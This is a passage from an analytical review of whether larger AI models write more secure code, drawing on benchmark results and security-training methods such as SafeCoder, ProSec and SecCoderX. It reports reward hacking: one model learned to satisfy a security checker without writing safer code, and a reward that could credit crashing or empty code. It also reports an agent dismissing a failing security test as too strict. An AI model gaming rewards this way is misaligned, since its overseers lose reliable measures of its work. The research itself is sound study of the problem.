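All the models' rewards rose steadily. But with static analysis or the scoring model, the smaller model's joint pass rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It was learning to satisfy the checker without writing safer code. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, also warns that training against vulnerabilities can reward anything that avoids a checker. If a reward meant to measure security can rise without the code getting safer, there is little reason to expect steady security gains from a reward that ignores security.

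Le and colleagues' experiment also supports scale in one respect. Two models of different sizes from the same family went through the same kind of training, and the larger one scored 18 to 25 points higher with each of the three rewards. However, the joint rate alone can't show whether the gap between functionality and security narrowed, because a larger model also writes more code that works. The choice of reward mattered nearly as much as size. The best and worst rewards were 20 points apart for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one.

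Veracode's results for OpenAI are harder to reconcile with the claim that ordinary post-training harms security. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, had a security pass rate of 70% in October 2025, while GPT-5-chat, which does not, had 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning may work like a code review, or that OpenAI may have deliberately included security in its training.

If OpenAI deliberately trained for security, the result supports the sceptics, since the gain came from a decision about training. But if the gain was a side effect of learning to reason, general training can improve security, and the premise is too strong. Outsiders can't tell which happened. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-5, so the result is not evidence that size caused the gain.

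Agents show the gap between functionality and security that would result from rewarding only functional code. Le and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, running in the OpenCode harness, passed the functional tests on 93.0% of SusVibes tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 28.5%. But insecure training code or requests that don't mention security could produce the same gap, so a wide gap is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

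### The shortest path through a request

CWEval's languages provide something close to a natural experiment, because the same 32 models wrote code for the same weaknesses with different libraries. One task is to verify a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that a website gives visitors when they log in and that their browsers send back as proof of identity. The token names the algorithm used for its signature. A secure program accepts only the algorithm it expects. In Python, the central call looks like this:

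```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

In Go, a call along these lines is enough:

```go
jwt.Parse(token, func(t *jwt.Token) (any, error) { return key, nil })
```

The Python call fails if the programmer leaves out the algorithm, while the Go call works without it. That requirement is why only 4% of working Python solutions were vulnerable, compared with 73% in Go. Model size can't explain the difference, because the same models wrote both.

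The percentage makes the flaw in the Go code look more serious than it is. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the insecure solutions accepted any algorithm in the HMAC family, to which HS256 belongs, but still required the secret key. An attacker can't produce a valid signature without the key, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could log in to 73% of these programs. The comparison is still good evidence about how models choose an approach.

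Unsafe YAML loading, a more dangerous mistake, affected about 80% of working Python solutions but none in JavaScript. Here the language was not the only difference, because the Python prompt had already imported the unsafe loader:

```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # the imported loader, unsafe
yaml.safe_load(text)             # the safe alternative
```

The safe call is shorter than the unsafe one. Models mostly chose the unsafe call because the prompt had presented it, so "shortest path" means the most obvious next step, not the fewest characters.

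Unpacking an archive is perhaps the most revealing case, because models often wrote the secure version themselves when they had no shortcut. The prompts for C and C++ included an example of extraction that didn't check where files would end up, and models copied it. In Python, they called a ready-made function, `extractall`, without the filter that makes it safe. In Go, with neither an example nor a ready-made function, most solutions checked that each file stayed inside the intended folder.

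Another possible explanation is that the models were imitating their training data, since public Go code for unpacking archives may include that check more often. The same doubt applies to the other contrasts, because a library's defaults affect both the code programmers publish and the code models write. The premises about training data and requests are therefore hard to test separately.

People who ask for help with code rarely mention security either. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 Stack Overflow questions, each containing vulnerable code. In one, a developer wanted to remove stray characters from the end of web addresses, but the code also turned off the check that confirms a website's identity. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all fixed the stray characters, and none mentioned the disabled check. Across the question sets, the models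 warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6% to 40% of cases. Those models are now old, but the study shows how easily a model can answer the question asked without mentioning a security problem in the code.

Asking chatbots for secure code helps, but in *Eradicating the Unseen* more than half of the programs were still vulnerable to path traversal. When the request asked for a secure version from the start, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable, down from 76 without that instruction. When the researchers instead asked the chatbots to secure code they had already written, 42 of 80 remained vulnerable. The missing instruction therefore explains only part of the problem.

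Models also do not follow everything in a prompt. *SoK* (2025), a review of security issues in AI coding tools, reports an experiment with 200 functions that had once contained a vulnerability. Models were no less likely to reproduce vulnerabilities when the prompt showed the repaired version of a function than when it showed the vulnerable one. The YAML result may differ because an imported loader is a tool the model can use for its task, whereas a repaired function is only an example, and the repair may be a single line that is easy to miss. Giving a model a secure tool may therefore work better than showing it secure code.

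The premise about requests is also weaker evidence against scale than it may appear. A request that omits a security requirement leaves a model room to go wrong, but a more capable model may learn to fill in the requirement, as an experienced programmer protects against cross-site scripting without being asked. OpenAI's flagships eliminated that flaw on CWEval even though the prompts never mentioned security.

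### More general code, more openings

The remaining premise, unlike the others, is that capability itself is a source of risk. The main example is the newer models' switch from plain text search to regular expressions, which lets an attacker keep a server busy by supplying both the pattern and the text.

Cannavale and colleagues found a closely related weakness, inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333), in none of the working solutions from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, but in 64% of those from GPT-4.1 and 75% of those from GPT-5.2. Out-of-bounds reads also became more common, which the researchers attribute to more elaborate code.

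But the pattern doesn't hold for Claude Sonnet. None of the four versions had the regular-expression weakness, although they too became more capable. Something in OpenAI's training may have encouraged this weakness, and Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether newer models' training favours such general code. These failures also add little to the overall gap because there are so few tasks per weakness.

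General code doesn't have to be insecure either. The same design is much safer in Go, whose standard regular-expression library guarantees that running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A model could also limit the length of the pattern or stop the search after a second. This premise is therefore a good reason not to expect steady progress on every weakness, but it's the weakest reason to expect a large gap to last.

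### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true today, a wide gap could still close. The sceptics need to show either that it is narrowing too slowly or that scale doesn't affect what keeps it open.

The speed at which the gap has narrowed is weak evidence that it will close. GPT's single-attempt gap on CWEval fell from 36.0 points to 14.4 in the 20 months to December 2025. If it kept falling by the same number of points each month, it would reach zero in early 2027. If it kept falling by the same percentage, it would still be about 6 points in August 2027 and would never quite reach zero. In July 2026, the gap would be about 7 points under the first projection and about 10 under the second. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a gap of 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month. Their setup was slightly different, but they let the model reason, which should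 have helped it. One data point can't establish a plateau, but this one suggests that the first projection is optimistic.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its explanation of why models write insecure code, and those causes can't be as hard to overcome as sceptics sometimes suggest. Cross-site scripting flaws should have persisted, because public code contains plenty of bad examples and the prompts didn't mention security, but OpenAI's models learned to avoid them. Either the company changed its training or greater capability was enough, and the published results don't show which.

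Only part of the argument is about scale. Training on more code with the same mix of secure and insecure examples leaves a model that imitates them with the same habits, unless a larger model gets better at recognising when care is needed. But developers can change the mix by filtering the training code or adding better examples. He et al. cite a hand-checked set of security fixes that gave better results than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

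The reward is even more clearly a choice. A company that spends ten times as much on training but keeps the same functional tests will still reward secure and insecure code equally if both pass. It could change that by adding security tests, without making the model larger. Library maintainers and the developers who write prompts control the defaults that steer models through a request. Only the move towards more general code might result from capability itself, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

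Livshits adds that attackers can use better models too, so code that withstands today's attacks may not withstand next year's. A fixed benchmark doesn't account for this. A model could pass every security test in CWEval while stronger attackers found flaws nobody had thought to test. Scaling could therefore close the measured gap between functionality and security without making the code safe for long.

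The argument is strongest against the strict claim that more size, data and computing power will be enough with everything else unchanged. It is much weaker as a forecast of what AI companies will release, because they rarely change only those three things. A company that starts rewarding secure code might close the gap between security and functionality within a few versions, and the sceptics would still be right that scale alone was not enough.

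## The case that capability gains will carry over to security

Optimists about scale think that writing secure code draws on abilities that AI companies are already improving for other reasons. They can accept much of what the sceptics say about training code and rewards, but they dispute that security is a separate subject that a model learns only if someone teaches it.

To write a secure function that unpacks archives uploaded to a website, a programmer needs to know that a filename inside an archive can point to a folder elsewhere on the server. The programmer also has to work out how an attacker could use such a filename, and to notice that the archives come from strangers, which may only be clear from another file in the project. More capable models know more, reason better about other people's plans and keep track of more code at once. They should therefore write safer code even if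 nobody trains them to. This should hold even if most of the archive code they learned from was careless, because human experts learned from careless code too.

Making a program secure also takes little extra code. Vero and colleagues compared working solutions to the same BaxBench tasks and found that the secure ones were only 5% longer on average. On tasks like these, a model that can write the insecure version is probably close to being able to write the secure one, provided it accounts for the security risk.

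### The jump in 2026 and the flat stretch before it

In the Agent Security League, the share of working patches that were secure rose from about 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable models made a similar jump at about the same time. These parallel gains suggest that security is related to general ability, though both companies may have started training their models for security.

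Earlier upgrades fit the argument less well. Before Astra, Endor Labs ran three successive OpenAI models in Codex. The joint pass rate was 21.8% for GPT-5.4, 22.4% for GPT-5.5 and 23.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (which Endor Labs later rescored at 20.1%). The functional rate rose by almost 8 points over the same releases, so the secure share of working patches stayed at about a third.

Google's upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is a harder case for optimists. Zhao and colleagues ran both models in three harnesses on the 200 SusVibes tasks, which involve adding features to large projects. Totaled across the harnesses, the number of working solutions rose from 112 to 252, but the number that were also secure rose only from 40 to 49.

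The secure share may have fallen because the additional tasks contained harder security traps, rather than because Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to writing insecure code. Even so, the result shows that a large gain in capability can bring almost no gain in security.

### Whether reasoning explains GPT-5's lead

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored 70% and 72% in Veracode's October 2025 tests, compared with 52% for the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat. If reasoning alone caused that gap, it would be a clear case of a general skill making code safer. Reasoning models from other companies also did better on average than non-reasoning models, according to Veracode (2025).

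However, GPT-5-chat is a separate model, not GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off, so its post-training may differ in other ways. Reasoning also isn't enough on its own to reach 70%, since two other reasoning models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, scored 59% and 55%.

Veracode suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on security, partly because the model's documentation reports scores on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence, because a company can test a skill without training it. The results by language are more suggestive, because newer models improved in C# and Java but stayed about level in Python and JavaScript. A general habit of checking one's own code should have helped in all four.

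Two DeepSeek models on BaxBench give a cleaner comparison because they share a base model, and so have the same size and pretraining. V3 answers directly, while R1 reasons first. Of V3's programs, 40% worked and 19% were both working and secure. For R1, the figures were 56% and 35%. Each model therefore produced working but insecure programs 21% of the time, but the secure share of working programs was 48% for V3 and 63% for R1. This suggests that training a model to reason can make its working code safer without making the model larger. It doesn't always do so, since about half of the working programs from both GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 were insecure.

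Most of OpenAI's progress on CWEval didn't depend on reasoning. Even with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's gap between functionality and security was less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's.

What a model reasons about probably matters. *SecureVibe* (2026) examines records of agents at work and marks where they planned for a security problem, wrote a protection against it or tested that protection. GPT-5.6 Sol did all three more often than the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B. Among Sol's working solutions, these steps were more common for the secure ones. Some tasks may make the danger obvious, which would prompt more thought about security and also make a secure solution more likely. Still, the pattern fits the view that reasoning helps when the model considers attackers, and post-training can determine whether it does.

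### Finding flaws and avoiding them

The most impressive evidence for the optimists comes from tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected organisations in spring 2026, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, six more than the next-best model. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest test network AISI had built.

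AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models then exceeded that projection.

Models' security skills seem to be a side effect of general progress. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same trend more widely. A model that can find flaws in someone else's code must have learned a good deal about what makes code insecure, so it seems natural to expect it to avoid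 such flaws in its own.

So far that knowledge has carried over only partly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attack tasks. On one benchmark, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. In another set of simulated attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. Astra also wrote more secure code than Sol, but more than half of its working patches in the League still had the vulnerability. Fable 5 is in the same class of model as Mythos, but Compagna (2026) reported that it ranked only in the middle of the League's table when used in Claude Code.

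One reason is that attackers and authors need different things. An attacker needs to find one flaw, while an author has to leave none. Appen's *Security Benchmark* illustrates the difference. Appen, a company that sells data and evaluation services for AI, gave 21 models code containing 141 vulnerabilities that experts had confirmed. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4%. Suppose that a program has three flaws and that a model finds each one with that probability, independently of the others:

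```
finds at least one:  1 − 0.376³ ≈ 0.95
finds all three:         0.624³ ≈ 0.24
```

The same model would almost always find a way in as an attacker, but would make the program safe only about a quarter of the time. To find all three flaws 95% of the time, it would have to find each one more than 98% of the time. Real flaws aren't independent, so the figures will differ, but attack scores can approach their maximum well before a model's own code is reliably secure.

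The other reason is that an attacker is told to look for flaws, while an author is usually told to build a feature. In the League, about 80% of Opus 4.8's working patches were vulnerable, although it could find most of the flaws in Appen's test. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a model may well leave weaknesses in its code that it could find if told to look.

### What a reminder changes

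If models know how to write secure code but don't use that knowledge, asking them to write secure code should help. A test of this should use a general reminder, because naming the weakness gives the model part of the answer.

Vero and colleagues tested two security prompts on BaxBench. One told the model to follow security best practices, and the other listed every weakness the attacks would target, with instructions for avoiding each. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

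| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6% | 32.9% | 20.7 | 61% |
| General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 11.0 | 76% |
| Weaknesses named | 41.0% | 35.4% | 5.6 | 86% |

The gap between the functional rate and the joint rate almost closed, mostly because the model produced working code less often. The functional rate fell by 12.6 points, while the joint rate rose by 2.5. In the OpenHands harness, naming the weaknesses raised the joint rate by 7.2 points, but the functional rate also fell, by more than 13 points.

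The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) improved considerably after the general reminder alone, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve significantly. Vero and colleagues infer that models may already have the knowledge they need but have to be steered towards using it, which is a fair conclusion for the reasoning models.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found the same pattern as BaxBench when the prompt included detailed security requirements. Attacks failed against 86% of the working solutions, up from 65% without the requirements, but the number of solutions that were both working and secure hardly changed (18 of 28 with the requirements, 17 without). When an agent wrote the code, that number fell slightly in both frameworks tested.

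On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger security help did not improve the joint rate. Their standard prompt already included a general security reminder, so they tested two stronger kinds of help on Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness. In one, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing the code. In the other, the prompt named the weakness that the security tests would check.

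| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Weakness named | 56.0% | 10.5% |

When the agent was told to concentrate on security, some insecure solutions became secure, but some secure ones stopped working. For example, the agent succeeded on a task from Wagtail, a system for managing websites, with the standard prompt but failed with the security prompt.

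The agent listed 7.5 weaknesses per task on average. It had listed the relevant weakness for about 74% of its working and secure solutions and about 61% of its working but vulnerable ones, so even when it wrote a vulnerability into the code, it had usually named that type of weakness in advance. Knowing which line of a 162,000-line project will cause a weakness is much harder than naming its type, and a more capable model might be better at it.

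In a July 2026 poster, *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues gave eight models three kinds of request: vague ones, ones that left out how the software would be used, and ones that asked for something unsafe, such as turning off a certificate check. More than 56% of each model's programs were vulnerable. More explicit security guidance cut this rate by 37% for Qwen3-4B, a small model, and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the benefit depended only modestly on size.

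Ma and colleagues did not test the programs for functionality, which is what suffered on BaxBench and SusVibes. In their published example, even the first prompt asked for secure code, and the second added a list of specific risks, so the example compares a vague reminder with a detailed one.

The guidance helped least when the request itself was unsafe. In that group, up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable, and the net improvement was only 12 points. Some of those reversals may be chance, because the models wrote new code each time. Since 48% of programs were secure before the guidance and 40% were vulnerable after it, 19% (0.48 × 0.40) would be expected to go from secure to vulnerable even if the two versions were unrelated.

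Several other experiments with models from 2024 and 2025 found small or inconsistent effects from security prompts. In *Broken by Default* (2026), security instructions cut the average vulnerability rate of five models from 64.8% to 60.8%. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), security guidelines raised GPT-4.1's joint rate from 6.7% to 9.5% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional rate from 16.2% to 9.5%. For the seven models in *CodeAssay* (2026), a security prompt made programs longer without consistently reducing the flaws a scanner found. *SecPI* reports that security reminders also lowered scores on ordinary programming problems where security wasn't at issue, by 4.1 points for o4-mini and 6.2 for o3.

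### The same test with newer models

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 vulnerabilities in real software. For each vulnerability, the agent fills in a function in one task, writes whole files in another and rebuilds a larger part of the project in the third. The instructions never mention security, but Wu and colleagues then reran four models with one added sentence asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

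| Model | Functional, without and with reminder | Joint, without and with reminder | Gap, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% and 87.6% | 24.7% and 46.2% | 64.4 and 41.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% and 87.6% | 21.3% and 38.2% | 65.8 and 49.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% and 91.8% | 22.0% and 37.6% | 67.3 and 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% and 70.4% | 18.0% and 19.1% | 55.6 and 51.3 |

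Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly doubled Sol's joint rate with almost no loss of functionality. The sentence contained no information about the weaknesses, so Sol must already have been able to write about 97 more secure solutions than it did by default. This is the best evidence for the optimists in any of these experiments. Three of the four models tested here also wrote safer code without giving up working code, unlike the older models on BaxBench.

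DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception, with a gain of five tasks out of 450. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to a reminder.

Even with the reminder, just under half of Sol's working solutions were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues conclude that models still lack some of the knowledge they need. But a model may have knowledge of a weakness and fail to apply it when the prompt asks only for security in general. Rerunning the same models with the weakness named in the prompt would help to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it.

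It also remains unclear whether more capable models will start to act as if they had been given the reminder, which matters more for scale. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, with prompts that described its features but left many security choices open. In every session, the agents prevented visitors from reading files outside the intended folder, without being asked. But they never limited repeated login attempts or added standard protective headers, both routine measures that the models could surely have described if asked.

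In a larger experiment on whole applications, Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, added a paragraph of security requirements to half of the prompts given to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Across the 400 applications, scanners reported about a third fewer problems in those built with the added paragraph, and serious problems in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. However, the agents also installed about twice as many outside packages, which brought in known vulnerabilities. They often added login or session software to applications that had no users. The agents seem to have built the protections named in the requirements whether or not the application needed them.

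An AI company could make its models behave as though every request included a sensible reminder, but that would be a change in post-training, not in scale. A reminder also isn't enough for the League's tasks, because the League already tells agents to follow security best practices, as Haynes notes.

### Where better programming helps

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the extent of the carry-over depends on the type of weakness. Pooled over six models and without a reminder, the joint rate was 34% for memory safety and 24% for handling files and paths, but 2.4% for server-side request forgery and 0.7% for exposing information.

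Checking that an index lies within an array is part of writing a function well, so a better programmer does it. But whether a response may include a customer's email address depends on a policy that the instructions never state. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without anticipating how people will use and attack it. Even with their reminder, these two groups of vulnerabilities stayed near the bottom. They make up 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, so a model that failed on them but solved all the others would score 90%.

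The joint rate stayed level or rose when agents went from filling in a function to rebuilding part of a project, even though the second task took about 27 times as much code on average. Keeping track of a large program may therefore not be the main obstacle for these models. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original, vulnerable design, while an agent starting fresh is free to choose a better one.

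Greater knowledge can even preserve a flaw. In a review of failed attempts, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. The League, by contrast, has to remove repairs that models have memorized.

Checking their own work didn't reliably help the models either. Kimi-K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports data from uploaded archives and wrote 33 checks for it. The checks caught a problem with corrupt files, but none led the model to fix the loader, which let an uploaded file choose what kinds of objects the program would create. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. In other tasks, Kimi-K3's tests revealed a security problem, but the model decided not to fix it because it considered the test too strict. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the safe loader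 for the import service, so more capable models sometimes avoid such mistakes without help.

### What a projection of the 2026 trend would assume

Any date projected from the League's 2026 results for when all working code will be secure depends heavily on which result the projection starts from. The three Codex results before Astra rose by less than a point per release, which would have put the next one at about 24%, but Astra reached 34.1%. A projection from Sol and Astra alone would err in the other direction by treating one unusual jump as the normal pace.

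Any such line also depends on the remaining tasks being no harder to secure than those already solved. The results for unstated policies make that doubtful. The line also depends on the League being able to keep removing remembered repairs as models memorise more of them, and on whatever caused the 2026 gains being repeatable.

Attributing the trend to scale also requires assuming that making models larger caused it. Nobody outside the companies can check this assumption for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, because their sizes are secret.

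## Training models on security itself

If ordinary training gives a model no reason to prefer secure code, developers can give it one by showing it secure and insecure versions of the same program, or by rewarding it for code in which a checker finds no flaw. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly on small models, and often report large gains in security. Those gains shrink, and sometimes turn into losses, when someone checks whether the secure programs still work.

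### Learning from code that people repaired

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeCoder, the method that later researchers usually try to beat. In instruction tuning, a stage of post-training, a model learns from requests paired with good answers. SafeCoder adds requests paired with two answers, a secure program and a vulnerable one that does the same job.

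The researchers looked for such pairs in 145 million recorded changes to public GitHub projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 150,000. Where possible, CodeQL then scanned the projects before and after each change, and it confirmed 1,211 security fixes. After removing surplus examples of two common weaknesses and cleaning the rest, the researchers kept 465 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a matching request that did not mention security. Adding an older dataset brought the total to 1,268 examples of 25 types of weakness.

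One request asks for a function that generates a key for RSA encryption. The two answers differ in a single number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # insecure, the key is too short
```

Training on every token would spend most of its effort on code that the two programs share. SafeCoder therefore compares them and marks only the tokens that differ, about 9% of a program on average. It then calculates two losses, which training tries to make as small as possible:

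```
secure loss   = − Σ m_t · log P(token t of the secure program)
insecure loss = − Σ m_t · log(1 − P(token t of the insecure program))
```

P is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the request and the code before that token. The mask m_t is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. The secure loss falls as the model makes the secure tokens more likely, and the insecure loss falls as it makes the insecure tokens less likely.

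Suppose each number is one token, and the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.2 and 1024 a probability of 0.7. The losses are 1.61 and 1.20, for a total of 2.81. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the total falls to 0.16.

The insecure loss is less useful when the mistake is an omission. The logging function that allows forged entries lacks a line but contains no wrong token. SafeCoder's rule, followed literally, would mark that line in the secure version and nothing in the insecure one, so only the secure loss would have any effect.

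To keep the model useful for other work, SafeCoder mixes these examples with a much larger set of ordinary ones, from which the model learns in the usual way. He and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 60 security-sensitive tasks. CodeQL found no flaw in 59% to 70% of the models' programs after ordinary instruction tuning, and in 89% to 93% with SafeCoder. The share of HumanEval problems solved fell by less than 3 points with SafeCoder.

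Two of the models, both versions of StarCoder, allow a rough comparison between training and size. With ordinary tuning, the version with 1 billion parameters had a security pass rate of 62.9%, and the version with 3 billion had 68.3%. SafeCoder raised the smaller model's rate to 92.1%, a gain about five times as large as the gain from tripling the size. But the rate includes programs that compile and do the wrong thing, because HumanEval tests function on a different set of problems.

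### Examples written by other models

Real security fixes are scarce and unevenly spread across vulnerability types. SafeCoder's search found 71 examples for cross-site scripting but only one for CWE-732 (incorrectly set access permissions). Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this shortage in *Secure-Instruct* by having language models write the examples.

They started from MITRE's catalogue, which describes each weakness and usually illustrates it with code. For each of 78 combinations of weakness and programming language, they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description and a sample and asked each model for ten vulnerable programs, 1,560 in total. They kept only the 475 in which two static-analysis tools, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the intended flaw. The models then wrote five repairs for each of these, and the tools checked that the flaw was gone. After the researchers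 removed near-copies of the test tasks, 856 pairs remained.

They also built a second dataset by asking for secure code directly and keeping the programs that passed both tools. This produced 15,600 secure programs, with no insecure counterparts, for about $224 in model fees. A model then wrote a request for each program, so that the program could serve as the answer.

Li and colleagues trained four models on each dataset and tested them on CWEval. The table shows joint pass rates. SafeCoder versions existed for only two of the models.

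| Model | Before | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, pairs | Secure-Instruct, secure code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.9% | 7.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 11.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 7.4% | – | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| StarCoder-1B | 6.1% | – | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The paper reports a 157.3% improvement for CodeLlama, which is a gain of 14 points from a very low starting score. Mistral gained about 6 points, and the other two models gained almost nothing.

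Some of the improvement may have little to do with security. The models had not been instruction-tuned before, and the share of HumanEval problems CodeLlama solved also rose from 25.5% to 35.6% after the training. Any good set of coding examples might have raised the joint rate somewhat by making more of the code work. Training a copy of CodeLlama on the same number of ordinary examples would have shown how much.

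Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the same size as CodeLlama, had a joint rate of 26.5% in Peng and colleagues' tests without any of this security training. About a year of general progress had raised the joint rate at least as much as Secure-Instruct did for CodeLlama, and that progress did not come from more parameters.

Li and colleagues also found that insecure examples made little difference. When they cut the secure-only dataset to about the size of the paired one, the four models' security pass rates differed by less than 3 points between the two datasets. In SafeCoder's tests, however, removing the loss term for insecure examples had lowered the rate by 5 points for one model and 11 for another.

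### Preferring the repaired version

SafeCoder adds security during instruction tuning, which comes early in post-training, so AI companies that use it have to repeat the later stages. *ProSec*, by Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), instead adds a final stage of preference training to a finished model. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

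Ordinary coding requests are poor material for security training, because only about 0.7% of those in a standard dataset led to code with a flaw that the researchers' scanner could detect. ProSec therefore has another language model combine ordinary requests with situations in which a particular weakness tends to occur. The model in training answers the new requests, and static analysis picks out the insecure answers. The same model is then told what is wrong with its code and writes a repair. Since both versions come from the model itself, training on them should change its other behavior less than training on code from another source would.

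The loss compares how likely the model finds the two answers:

```
loss = −log σ(β · (A_preferred − A_rejected) − γ)
```

A is an answer's average log-probability per token, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants. The loss is small when the model assigns a clearly higher probability to the repaired answer than to the insecure one.

Models trained only on such pairs can overcorrect. For example, they may add a call that makes text safe for a web page to programs that only print to the screen. ProSec therefore includes reversed pairs, in which the request is ordinary and the better answer is the one without the security fix.

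An experiment with fewer reversed pairs shows why they matter. Before training, 41% of the model's code was vulnerable, and it solved 43% of ordinary programming problems. After training with a tenth of the available reversed pairs, 6% of its code was vulnerable, but it solved 15% of the problems. With seven-tenths, the figures were 26% and 45%. Judged by a security scan alone, the model that solved the fewest problems would have ranked far above the others.

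In the main tests, ProSec cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's code that was vulnerable from 52% to 26%, and the model did slightly better than before on general programming. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether the security-sensitive programs worked, so they did not measure how often the code was both secure and functional.

### Rewarding secure code

Reinforcement learning lets a model try its own solutions instead of imitating fixed ones, but it requires a way to score each attempt. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) built SecCoderX, described in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether a program contains a given type of weakness. This model then scored smaller coding models' answers to 24,000 requests designed to provoke weaknesses.

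The obvious danger is that a model learns to write almost nothing, since an empty program has no vulnerabilities. SecCoderX discourages this by comparing each new answer with the one the model gave before training:

```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

Format is 1 if the code is correctly marked as code. Security is 2 if the scoring model finds no flaw and 0 if it does. Length is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or at most 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. Similarity measures how closely the two programs' structures match, from 0 to 1.

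If the insecure program has 20 lines, repeating it gets a reward of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A repair that adds two lines, with a similarity of 0.9, gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8. An empty function gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. But the reward is computed without running the program, so a repair that crashes would also get 7.8 if it had the same length and structure. Wu and colleagues considered functional tests too expensive to write for so many requests.

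They then compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec. The table shows the three methods' joint scores on CWEval, from 0 to 100. The joint score gives partial credit, so a secure program that passes half of its functional tests counts as half a success, whereas the joint pass rate counts it as a failure.

| Model | Unchanged | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
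| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 34.3 |

SafeCoder and ProSec made every model worse. The result for the larger Qwen is a little unfair to ProSec, which is meant to train a model on its own answers, because Wu and colleagues trained that Qwen on pairs made for CodeLlama. SecCoderX did better, but it improved the larger Qwen by 1.4 points, or fewer than two of 119 tasks, and made CodeLlama slightly worse.

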